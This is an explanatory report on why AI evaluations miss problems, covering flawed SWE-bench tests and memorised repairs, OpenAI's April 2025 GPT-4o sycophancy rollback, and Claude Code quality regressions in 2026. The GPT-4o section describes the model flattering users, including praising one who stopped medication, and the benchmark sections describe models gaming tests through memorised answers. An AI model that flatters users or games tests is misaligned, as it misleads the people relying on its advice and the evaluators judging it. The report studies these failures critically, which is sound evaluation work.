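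OpenAI had a commercial reason to criticise the test. Its GPT-5.5 had scored 58.6% on Pro against 80.3% for Claude Mythos 5, and the withdrawal came in the same week as its next model's launch. But others had reached similar conclusions. Artificial Analysis had removed Pro from its coding index in mid-June, after finding that some models copied repairs from the project's history. With the replacement test, GPT-5.5 in Codex rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's Claude Code, which had 73. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the older benchmark "Flawed", although Epoch AI had earlier put its error rate at 5–10%.

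### How strict tests lower scores and weak tests raise them

Strict tests lower the score by rejecting some correct repairs, and weak tests raise it by accepting some wrong ones. A benchmark can have both faults, which can partly cancel out in the total but still distort comparisons.

Suppose two models each attempt 100 problems. Model A repairs 60 correctly and model B repairs 50. The tests reject 20% of correct repairs and accept 20% of wrong ones. The last column shows model B's score if it has memorised the names and extra requirements that the tests check for, so that all its correct repairs pass.

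| | Model A | Model B | Model B with memorised details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct repairs | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| Correct repairs that pass | 48 | 40 | 50 |
| Wrong repairs that pass | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Score | 56% | 50% | 60% |

Model A's score of 56% is close to the true 60%, but its lead over Model B has shrunk from ten points to six because the worse model produces more wrong repairs that the weak tests accept. If B has memorised the details of the official repairs, it wins by four points without being any better at repairing software. Unfair tests therefore increase the advantage from contamination, since a model that remembers the official repair can meet requirements that an uncontaminated model has no way to infer.

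To measure the effect of weak tests, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, wrote stronger ones for half of the problems in Verified. They used code-analysis tools to find lines related to the repair that no test ran, and had an LLM write tests for those lines. They then had the LLM write faulty repairs that passed all the existing tests, and added tests to catch them. One Django problem involves passing a database password to a program that accepts only text, so the official repair converts the password to text first. The original test tried only a password that was already text, so 25 AI-written repairs passed without the conversion, though they would have failed on a password stored as a number.

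The 30 leading agents had produced 11,041 repairs that passed the original tests, and about one in five (2,184) failed the stronger ones. The top agent's score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place, and the second-place agent moved up to first even though its score dropped from 77.4% to 65.4%.

One in five is probably too high an estimate of how many repairs were wrong, because the stronger tests can be too strict. Yu and colleagues based them on the official repairs, and had to revise or remove new tests in 53 of the 500 problems when they inspected them all. Even then, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, found that the tests had misjudged some repairs in a sample of 90 from Django. They judged eight of the 60 repairs marked wrong to be correct, and three of the 30 marked correct to be wrong. For 32 of the 55 repairs they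 counted as wrong, the failed test may check for something the issue never required. Numeric passwords may be an example.

An LLM judge can't easily replace the tests. Shen and colleagues also had Claude Opus 5.5 review the 90 repairs, with tools to run the code and write its own tests. At high effort, it accepted 45% of the wrong repairs, although some of those may have failed only on an unstated requirement. It accepted wrong repairs more often when it had memorized the official repair, so contamination can affect the judge as well as the model under test.

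### Would the maintainers accept the code?

Code can pass a fair and thorough set of tests and still be code that a project doesn't want, for example because it is hard to read or ignores the project's conventions. Maintainers decide which changes a project accepts. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four active maintainers to review 296 AI-written changes, most of which had passed the tests in Verified. Two of the maintainers work on scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. They reviewed the changes on GitHub, as they normally would, without being told whether a person or an AI had written them.

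Maintainers disagree with each other, and their own judgment varies from day to day, so METR also gave them 47 human-written repairs that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of those. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate got an adjusted score of 50%. METR assumed the maintainers would reject every change that had failed the tests.

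After this adjustment, the share of problems on which maintainers would merge the AI's change was on average 24.2 percentage points lower than the share on which the change passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. These figures imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of the problems and wrote a change the maintainers would accept on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment.

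Reviewers often rejected changes for poor code quality, but they also rejected some that broke other code and some that passed the tests without fixing the fault. A repair that doesn't work is a more serious problem than sloppy style, which takes a reviewer some time to deal with, because the tests were supposed to catch faulty repairs.

The 95% interval for the 24.2-point gap is about 19 to 29 points, but it leaves out the uncertainty in the 68% acceptance rate for human repairs. That rate is based on only 47 repairs, and the true rate could plausibly be from 55% to 81%. A raw score of 34%, which adjusts to 50% at the 68% rate, could therefore adjust to between 42% and 62%. The gap also varied between projects, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest, and three projects are too few to say what is typical.

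The study also put the AI at a disadvantage by giving each model only one attempt, while a human programmer usually gets comments from a maintainer and tries again. METR therefore doesn't conclude that the models couldn't write acceptable code, and it thinks better prompts could fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, which several generations of models have since replaced. Other conditions favoured the AI, since METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests and removed leftover debugging files before the review.

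METR's results also differ from OpenAI's on how often strict tests reject good work. The maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a valid change for only one of the problems. OpenAI had found unfair tests or descriptions in more than half of its sample. Both results can be right, because OpenAI picked problems that a strong model kept failing, and many changes that fail an unfair test can still be wrong. METR didn't pick its 31 changes at random, so its result can't establish how often tests reject valid changes.

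The closest thing to an update of the study is FrontierCode, a benchmark with much harder tasks. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes how more than 20 open-source maintainers wrote tasks for their own projects, spent over 40 hours on each and defined what they would be willing to merge. In June 2026 Claude Fable 5 scored about 80% on SWE-bench Pro but only 29.3% on FrontierCode, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains*. This suggests that high scores on older tests still overstate how often a model's code is ready to merge. But the harder tasks must account for some of the difference, and Cognition sells a coding agent, so it has an interest in which qualities the benchmark rewards.

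Maintainers' approval is also an imperfect standard, because they can judge whether code is readable by reading it but need measurements to tell whether it is faster. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 AI-written changes that maintainers had merged and that were meant to make software faster. Nine brought no significant gain or made the software slower.

### How common these weaknesses are

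Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what people take it to measure. SWE-bench Verified measures whether a model can change old versions of 12 Python projects so that certain tests pass. A programmer's work also includes deciding what to build, answering a reviewer's comments and keeping the code usable for years, so the score is not the share of that work a model can do, though readers often take it that way.

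In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) looked for such weaknesses in 445 papers that introduced benchmarks at leading conferences. Twenty-nine experts reviewed the papers using the same set of questions. Almost every paper had at least one weakness. Only 53.4% gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure, and only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks, so SWE-bench was better than most by that standard.

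About a fifth of the papers didn't define the ability they wanted to measure. Nearly half of those that did used a contested definition, as is often the case for terms such as "harmlessness". A team needs to define what it is measuring to check whether its test items are fair.

The review supports a fairly limited generalisation. Bean and colleagues examined how researchers had designed and described their benchmarks but didn't check every answer key, so their figures don't mean that 16% or 30% of the items in a typical benchmark are broken. They covered papers published up to 2024 and could have missed tests that companies released without peer review, as OpenAI did with Verified. Most papers had one main reviewer, and when two experts reviewed the same paper, they agreed only moderately.

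Their discussion of GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, shows that a benchmark can support one claim better than another. They consider it generally valid as a test of school arithmetic, though models do notably worse on new questions of the same kind, probably because the models have seen the old ones. It is much weaker evidence of general logical reasoning. Likewise, a high score on SWE-bench is good evidence that a model can repair small, well-described faults in well-known Python projects, but weaker evidence of how it will perform on a company's private code in another language.

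A benchmark's name can also mislead. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, compared how 56 benchmarks ranked 53 models. Two reasoning tests often ranked models no more alike than a reasoning test and a knowledge test did, though they should have if the two kinds of test measured different things. BBQ, a well-known test of social bias, also has an accuracy score, which ranks models more like reasoning tests do than like other bias tests do. A developer who reports only that score may be showing that its model reasons well, but little about its bias. The study covered only tests with a single question and reply, so it can't show whether coding agents' scores have the same problem.

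### What public benchmarks still do well

Public benchmarks can still show large differences. GPT-4o solved 33% of Verified in 2024, and the best models solved about 95% two years later. Weak tests and memorised answers inflated the later scores, but they probably don't account for all 62 points. METR's maintainers also accepted far more changes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Differences of two or three points between leading models are less reliable, because harness settings, faulty problems and memorised answers can each produce a larger gap.

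A shared set of problems is also useful for comparisons that change only one thing. When Epoch AI improved its harness in February 2026 and retested key models, their scores rose significantly. What the models had memorized was the same in both tests, so contamination is a poor explanation for the rise. A team can likewise use an old benchmark to check that a new prompt or tool hasn't made its coding agent worse. Saturation, where nearly every model scores close to the maximum, matters less for this purpose. An agent that solves 95% of the 500 problems has only 25 left on which to improve, but a regression could show up on any of the 475 it already solves.

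Publishing a benchmark also lets outsiders find and fix its flaws. OpenAI's engineers could find the missing function name, and Yu and colleagues could strengthen the tests, because anyone can download the problems and the official repairs. But publication also let models train on them. A company that keeps its benchmark secret avoids much of this contamination, but outsiders have to trust that its tests are fair.

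A team choosing a coding model can use public scores to narrow a long list to three or four candidates. It can then test those on about 50 recent bugs from its own code, which no outside model has trained on if the code is private. The team should write down every name and behaviour that the tests require, remove the later history from the agent's copy of the code, and have the code's maintainers review a sample of the AI's changes that pass, mixed with some of their colleagues' work. If the maintainers would accept 60% of the AI's changes and 70% of their colleagues', the model is nearly as acceptable as a colleague on that kind of work, regardless of its SWE-bench score.

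## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: good test results, bad behaviour

A company's private tests avoid some of the faults of public benchmarks, but they can still leave out an important behaviour. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update did well in the company's tests, and the users who tried it early liked it. Four days after the rollout began, OpenAI started to withdraw the update because it had made the model too sycophantic.

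Sycophancy is a tendency to tell people what they want to hear instead of what is true or useful. In one exchange reported by CNN (2025), a user claimed to have sacrificed three cows and two cats to save a toaster. ChatGPT replied that the user had valued the toaster more and that this was "not 'wrong'". Another user said they had stopped taking their medication, and the chatbot said it was proud of them. OpenAI declined to comment on that case (Gerken, *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*). A test for hallucination would miss the problem, since neither reply makes a factual claim that a grader could look up. Screenshots like these don't establish how often the model behaved this way.

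### From rollout to rollback

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. Staff watched early usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday they could see something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, ChatGPT's standing instructions. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week (OpenAI, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*).

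Willison (2025) compared the two system prompts. The old one told the model to "match the user's vibe", and the new one told it to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Willison later added that OpenAI had ruled out the old wording as the cause and that the new prompt was only a stopgap. The new instruction could still reduce the flattery even though the old one hadn't caused it. OpenAI also says that system prompts affect a model's behaviour less than further training does, which is why it still had to replace the model.

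### What the four kinds of check reported

The update had gone through four kinds of check before its release.

| Check | Result | Why it missed the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat quality, personality and usefulness | Generally good, including on behaviour | None of them tracked sycophancy |
| Spot checks by expert testers | Some testers felt that the model was slightly off | OpenAI gave more weight to the good numbers |
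| Safety evaluations | No failure that stopped the launch | They mostly looked for harm by malicious users |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version | Approval can reward flattery |

The safety evaluations included questions about suicide and health, but they mostly covered people who try to misuse the model, whereas flattery harms users who have asked for nothing improper.

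*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), adds detail from current and former employees. Engineers made many versions of the update and kept a handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. In the A/B test, users preferred the replies of a version called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI released HH even though the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought it did too much to prolong conversations and validate the user.

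The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the tone team had set up a discussion channel about sycophancy before the launch. If they are right, OpenAI had a specific concern that it could have checked within days.

For example, staff could have written 100 messages in which a user proposes a bad plan, given them to both versions, and asked people to grade the replies without knowing which version wrote them. If the old version endorsed 20% of bad plans and the new one 40%, a test of that size would find a statistically significant difference almost 90% of the time, even without a paired comparison. It would have taken little work to resolve a conflict between the experts' judgment and the A/B test results this way.

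### When users approve of the wrong thing

A larger A/B test would not have solved the problem, because it would only have measured approval more precisely. Suppose users rate 1,000 replies from each version. Of these, 950 answer routine requests, and users approve of 80% of them whichever version they come from. The other 50 answer someone asking about a bad plan. Users approve of 40% of the old version's replies, which criticise the plan, and 90% of the new version's, which praise it.

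| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Approved replies to routine requests | 760 of 950 | 760 of 950 |
| Approved replies about bad plans | 20 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Overall approval | 78.0% | 80.5% |

The new version wins by 2.5 points entirely because it gives worse advice. Choosing among several candidates makes such a result more likely, because the most flattering one has an advantage.

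The newsletter Interconnects argues that sycophancy probably results when the person who writes a prompt also rates the answer. Someone who has just described their own business idea is a poor judge of whether it deserves praise. A team can reduce this bias by having people with no stake in the idea rate the answer, though these raters may know less about what the user needed.

Counting return visits has a similar weakness. People may come back to an assistant because it is useful, or because they have grown dependent on it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe research by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that included a month-long study of 981 people. On average, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may not have caused these outcomes, since people who are already struggling may use a chatbot more. Still, the finding is a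 good reason not to treat more use as proof of a better product.

A small A/B test is also unlikely to detect rare harms. After a later model's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a test group of 10,000 people would contain about seven such users. If a new version doubled that number to 14, the increase would not be statistically significant and would barely affect average satisfaction.

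### Several good changes, one bad combination

In the stage of training that shapes a model's behaviour, the model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and high-scoring replies become more likely. The April update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Although each change had looked beneficial on its own, OpenAI tentatively believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

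As a simplified example, suppose that when a user proposes a bad plan, the existing signals score an honest reply 5 points above a flattering one, and training teaches the model to give the higher-scoring reply. Three new changes each add 2 points to the flattering reply. The honest reply still leads by 3 points with one change and by 1 with two, but with all three the flattering reply leads by 1. Testing each change separately would show an honest model every time.

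In this example, removing any one of the changes would make the model honest again, so calling one of them the cause would be misleading. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to too much weight on exchanges that users had liked. OpenAI itself says only that each change may have contributed. Neither source gives results for versions with one change removed, which would show how much each change mattered.

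Testing every combination of changes soon becomes impractical. Three changes make eight possible versions, counting the original, and ten make 1,024. A team can instead test all the changes together and, if the result is bad, remove them one at a time. OpenAI evaluated the combined model before launch, which is the right stage to catch an interaction between changes. But this works only if the tests measure the behaviour that the interaction affects.

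The thumbs-up signal also made the A/B test less independent, because OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn users' approval and then used approval as evidence that the training had worked. This resembles scoring a prompt on the questions used to tune it, but testing on new users would not fix the problem the way new questions would, because new users would be just as susceptible to flattery.

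Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the March version, which OpenAI restored in the rollback, was also sycophantic. OpenAI didn't want to go back further because doing so would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. A comparison with the previous version can show that a fault has grown, but it will show no regression if both versions endorse 30% of bad plans. A team therefore also needs a fixed limit that every version must meet.

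### Promises and later results

OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to spot checks, sometimes let volunteers try a model before release, and announce even subtle updates. Its release notes now cover some small changes. In January 2026, for example, OpenAI announced that it had edited a system prompt to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational.

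OpenAI published its first sycophancy scores with GPT-5 in August 2025. It tested the models on a fixed set of messages that resembled real traffic and could provoke a bad reply. The latest version of GPT-4o scored 0.145, where lower is better. GPT-5's fast model, gpt-5-main, scored 0.052, which is 64% lower, and gpt-5-thinking scored 0.040. In early A/B tests, OpenAI measured sycophancy in a random sample of replies. It was 69% less common with gpt-5-main than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

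The offline and online results both show less sycophancy, so a real improvement is likely. But OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If the same grader produced the training score and the test results, the model may have learned to avoid only the kinds of flattery that the grader detects. The online percentages also don't show how common sycophancy still was, because a fall from 40% of replies to 10% and a fall from 4% to 1% are both reductions of 75%.

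OpenAI soon used its new tests on a smaller change. After users complained that GPT-5 was too formal, OpenAI made the model warmer and added phrases such as "Good question". It announced that internal tests showed "no rise in sycophancy". The forum post *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, which quotes the announcement, complains that "Great question!" was appearing where it hadn't before. Both claims could be true if the test counted only praise that distorts the answer.

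The definition also matters when outsiders compare models. In a May 2026 quotation published by Willison (2026), Anthropic says its automatic classifier looked at whether its model Claude would push back, keep its position when challenged, and give praise in proportion to merit. Like tests of abstention, a test of proportionate praise needs cases of both kinds, in this case good ideas and bad ones.

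Independent results for OpenAI's newer models are mixed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that psychiatrists at Stanford University, working with the non-profit Common Sense Media, found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it missed harmful patterns over long conversations. The MIT researchers also found a significant improvement in simulated crises, but not in how the model responded to people who felt addicted to chatbots. These studies cover the most dangerous situations, so a model could improve in them and still praise bad business plans.

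Wizwand's April 2026 table, *Sycophancy detection on SYCON-Bench*, suggests less progress. It lists sycophancy rates of 53% for GPT-5.2 and 34% for GPT-4o on 100 items. This is weak evidence from a site that collects other people's results, and GPT-5.2 is a later model than the one in OpenAI's comparison. The gap is probably too large to be chance, but it may come from a different definition of sycophancy.

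### Emotional reliance, and another conflict between tests

In October 2025 OpenAI added a test of emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy dependence on the chatbot. The company had worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reported that replies falling short of its standards in sensitive conversations had dropped by 65–80%. Later versions of the test use a simulated user who responds to the model over many turns. OpenAI reported that the share of acceptable replies rose from 94.5% for GPT-5.1 Instant to 99.2% for GPT-5.3 Instant.

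OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the models it introduced to ChatGPT in August, has no section on sycophancy but reports three of these simulated-user tests. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.1% on emotional reliance, not significantly different from its predecessor's 98.9%. On self-harm, the score fell significantly, from 96.7% to 90.1%, so the share of unacceptable replies tripled. OpenAI saw no increase in bad replies in its online experiments and released the model, saying it would investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

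As in April 2025, OpenAI went ahead because of good online results despite a warning sign in another test. It had a better case this time because it had looked for the specific harm online, the simulated conversations are deliberately difficult, and the new score was still above the 85.2% of a version released in May. But serious conversations about self-harm are a small part of traffic, so a limited online experiment could easily miss an increase in harm. OpenAI's promise evidently didn't mean that every significant decline would stop a launch. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all three tests.

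### Is a new test after each failure enough?

Adding a test after a failure can stop the same fault from returning unnoticed, but OpenAI could have known to test for sycophancy beforehand. A researcher had described the risk in 2021, Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022, and OpenAI's own rules for its models, the Model Spec, already discouraged it. A developer with written rules for its model's behaviour can check before launch that each rule has a test.

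Tests also don't remove the causes of sycophancy. Experts told Fortune (2025) that targeted fixes might bring small improvements, but that fully addressing the problem would require bigger changes to how companies develop and train models. Commercial pressure matters too. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and an accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Many users had objected when OpenAI first replaced GPT-4o, and the company restored it for paying customers before retiring it from ChatGPT in February 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* reports that OpenAI officials had found it difficult to contain the model's potential for harm.

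To find faults that nobody has listed, a team needs either people who read conversations without looking for a particular error or the untargeted audits of simulated traffic described later in this report. It should also decide before the launch what to do if those people object. A reasonable rule would be to hold the release until someone has turned the objection into a small test and run it on both the old and new versions. The GPT-4o update lasted a few days, and this rule might have delayed it by about as long.

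## Claude Code in spring 2026: a prompt change that passed its tests

OpenAI missed the flattery in GPT-4o because none of its evaluations measured it. A team can also measure the right quality but miss a decline in it because its tests include too few of the tasks where the decline appears. This happened to Anthropic in April 2026 with Claude Code, an agent that reads and edits a programmer's files and runs commands on their computer. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on April 23, traced weeks of complaints to three separate changes.

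| Change | In force (2026) | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Fault that repeatedly deleted earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Prompt line limiting the length of answers | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

The problems came from changes to the settings, the prompt and the harness. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. The models stayed the same, and developers who used them through Anthropic's API, the interface for other companies' software, saw no decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first it couldn't distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and neither its staff's own use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems.

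### A limit of 25 words between steps

Anthropic made the prompt change to prepare for a new model, Opus 4.7, which tends to write more than its predecessor. The extra text helps the model with hard problems but also uses more tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. As one of several measures to shorten the output, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt. The line limited text between tool calls (steps such as opening a file or running a test) to 25 words, and final responses to 100 words "unless the task requires more detail".

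Anthropic tested the line internally for several weeks, and the evaluations it ran showed no regression. It released the line on April 16 with Opus 4.7. While investigating the complaints, the company tested the prompt on a broader set of evaluations, and one showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the line on April 20.

Anthropic doesn't explain why the limit hurt performance. One plausible explanation is that the agent uses the text between steps as working notes. If it writes down that a function is called from three other files, it can refer to that note when it edits the function later. Manik and Wang's tests, described earlier, showed how much worse some models do when they must answer without written steps. The effect on Opus 4.7 should be much smaller, because it can also reason separately before it writes.

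The limit on final answers had an exception for tasks that need more detail, but the 25-word limit had none. Cat Wu, who works on Claude Code, later described the general problem in an interview with Willison, *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (2026). Her team had found instructions in the prompt that were right about 90% of the time, such as always checking a change to a web page by running it. The model receives such an instruction every time, including the roughly 10% of cases where it is wrong.

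Releasing the line on the same day as a new model also made the cause harder to find, because anyone who switched to Opus 4.7 on April 16 got a new model and a new prompt at once. People who stayed on Opus 4.6 got only the new prompt, so comparing their results before and after would have shown its effect more clearly.

### Removing lines to measure their effect

Anthropic found the drop by ablation, which means removing one part of a system and measuring what changes. For a prompt, the team runs its evaluations with the full text, deletes one line, and runs the same items again. If the score is 77% with the line and 80% without it, the line lowers the score by three points. If the score doesn't change, the line may be unnecessary, or the evaluation may have no items that depend on it.

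Deleting lines one at a time can miss a harmful pair. Suppose a prompt contains both the word limit and an older instruction to be concise, and either is enough to lower the score from 80% to 77%. Deleting one leaves the other in place, so the score stays at 77% and each line looks harmless. The score returns to 80% only when both are deleted. Lines can also be harmful only in combination, like the training changes in the GPT-4o update, and Anthropic says that the length limit hurt coding quality in combination with other prompt changes. A team should also try deleting related lines as a group.

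Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, recommends a more drastic version. In July he told an audience to delete the whole prompt, use the product for real work, and restore a line only after the model has repeatedly made the mistake that the line prevented (Vonk, 2026, *Delete your CLAUDE.md every six months*). This clears out instructions that newer models no longer need. Vonk had 413 lines of personal instructions for Claude Code, each added after the model did something wrong, and had never removed any. But someone who judges the results by eye will notice only large effects. A 3% drop might mean three more failures in every 100 tasks, which few people would spot in a week's work.

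Measuring every line on many evaluations causes the opposite problem, false alarms. Testing 40 lines on 20 evaluations takes 800 comparisons. If no line had any effect and the results were independent, about 20 would still show a statistically significant harm by chance, at the usual threshold. Anthropic's finding could in principle be such a false alarm, since only one evaluation showed the drop. The company doesn't give the number of test items or an error margin, or say whether 3% means percentage points. Chance is less likely because both models showed the drop, but they probably faced the same tasks, so an unlucky selection could have affected both. Little is lost by removing one line, so it made sense to act before anyone was certain. If removing a line would lose something valuable, a team should first repeat the comparison on new items.

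Users' experience after April 20 doesn't settle the question. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes a Reddit user who reported that the prompt still contained instructions to be brief and wrote a script to counteract them. InfoQ treats the user's better results as support for Anthropic's diagnosis. But the script countered five unwanted behaviors at once, so the improvement can't be attributed to answer length.

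### Why the first evaluations showed nothing

Random variation can hide a small loss in a small test, as the earlier section on sample sizes explained. Adding more items won't help if they are all tasks that the change doesn't affect. Suppose the 25-word limit makes no difference to short repairs but lowers success on long jobs, with dozens of steps, from 70% to 60%. The measured loss then depends on the share of long jobs in the test.

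| Share of long jobs in the test | Measured loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0 points |
| 10% | 1 point |
| 30% | 3 points |

Testing the change on a million short repairs would give a very precise estimate of zero effect and still miss a loss on longer tasks. Averaging over several evaluations also hides a loss, because a 3-point drop on one evaluation out of ten lowers the average by only 0.3 points. A team should look at the score for each kind of task and set a maximum drop for each. Before testing a change, it should also ask which tasks the change is most likely to harm. A limit on writing between steps would most likely harm tasks with many steps, in which something the agent learns early matters much later.

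### Lower effort: a small measured loss that users noticed

The evaluations did detect a loss of quality from the first of the three changes, which lowered the default reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it acts. In February, Anthropic had set the default for Opus 4.6 to high, and some users complained that the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In internal tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results but was much faster on most tasks. It also avoided the very long waits and let users do more before they reached their usage limits. On March 4, Anthropic made medium the default and explained why in a message inside the product.

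Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. The tests had measured both sides of the tradeoff, but they couldn't show how much users cared about each. A pass rate also gives every failure the same weight, however long it takes to fix. Suppose medium effort saves one minute on each of 100 tasks and causes two additional failures. If each failure takes 20 minutes to fix, users save 60 minutes overall. If each takes two hours, because the mistake surfaces only after other code depends on it, they lose 140 minutes.

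Anthropic first tried to solve this with startup notices and an on-screen selector that made the setting easier to see and change, but most users stayed on medium. A team looking only at usage data might have concluded that these users were content. On April 7, after more complaints, Anthropic restored the high default, and it later set an even higher one for Opus 4.7. Since most people keep the default, that is the setting to test before a release.

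### A fault that appeared only after an hour's break

The second change was meant to save time and money for people who returned to an old session. With every request, Claude Code sends the model the conversation so far, including the model's earlier reasoning, so that the reasons for each edit remain available to it. Anthropic's servers cache a processed copy of the conversation, which makes the next request faster and cheaper. They discard the copy after a period without activity, and must then process the whole conversation again when the user returns. In an extreme example from Cherny, reported by InfoQ, a user with 900,000 tokens of history takes an hour's break, and their next message uses a large part of their usage allowance.

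Anthropic therefore decided that when a user resumed a session that had been idle for over an hour, Claude Code would delete old reasoning once. A bug made it repeat the deletion at every later turn, keeping only the most recent block. If the user sent a message while the model was in the middle of a step, even the reasoning for the current task disappeared. The model carried on without the reasoning behind its work, which made it forgetful and repetitive and led to odd tool choices. The repeated deletions also stopped the cache from working, which Anthropic believes is why some users' allowances ran out faster than expected.

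The change had passed human and AI reviews, automated tests of single functions and of the whole program, and a period of staff use. A test that starts a new session for every item could never have triggered the fault. Staff had a better chance of finding it, but many were using a version with new features under test, and an unrelated internal experiment with message queues made the fault harder to reproduce. Another unrelated change, to how the program displayed reasoning, suppressed the fault in most command-line sessions, even when Anthropic tested the public version. Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause.

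Idle sessions, which Anthropic calls a corner case, are how some people normally work. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a blog post named after Anthropic's, Willison (2026) counted 11 such sessions on his computer after closing dozens more. He estimated that he spent more time in them than in new ones. A team can use its logs to check what share of messages comes from a situation before dismissing it as rare.

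This fault is also much easier to test for than a small decline in quality. A program can create a session, set its last activity to 61 minutes ago, send three messages and check that the third request still contains the model's reasoning about the first. No grader has to judge the model's answers, and one trial is enough.

Stella Laurenzo, a Claude Code user, audited 6,852 of its session files. According to InfoQ, the audit showed that the agent had shifted from researching the code first to editing it first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Lower effort and lost reasoning could each have caused this pattern, so the audit can't separate their effects. Pass rates can miss such a change, but the number of files the agent reads before its first edit is easy to track, and a sudden fall would have given Anthropic a reason to investigate sooner.

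### Three server faults in August and September 2025

Anthropic had faced similar complaints the year before, but the causes then were in the servers that run the models, so they also affected developers using the API. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping faults.

| Fault | Dates (2025) | Models | Share of requests affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | From August 5, with fixes from September 4 | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
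| Wrong characters appeared in answers | August 25 to September 2 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Not published |
| The likeliest next word sometimes dropped out | From late August, with fixes on September 4 and 12 | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Not published |

In the first fault, some ordinary requests went to servers that Anthropic had configured for extremely long inputs. On August 29, a routine change to how it spread work across servers sent many more requests there. The share of requests misrouted was never above 16%, but small risks add up over many requests, and about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. A conversation that reached the wrong server tended to stay there, so some users had a bad experience for hours while others noticed nothing. The share of misrouted Sonnet 4 requests peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004%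 on Google's.

The second fault came from a wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to words that should have been very unlikely, so an answer in English might contain a Thai greeting, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* quotes Anthropic's notice that Opus 4.1 had been worse for 56.5 hours. Willison adds that complaints about declining models often turn out to be unfounded, which helps explain why a developer may be slow to believe them.

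A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the third fault for months. Before a model picks its next word, the software narrows the choice to the most likely candidates, and Anthropic used a fast approximate method to find them. On some TPU configurations, this method returned completely wrong candidates. Engineers removed the workaround in August because they believed they had fixed the cause. The fault depended on how many requests a chip was processing at once and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

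Anthropic admits that it relied too much on noisy evaluations. If a model normally succeeds on 80% of tasks but on only 60% when a request goes to the wrong server, and 0.8% of requests are affected, its overall success rate falls by 0.16 points. Detecting that drop would take hundreds of times as many test items as detecting a 3-point drop. If all the test requests went to the right servers, adding more items would not reveal the problem.

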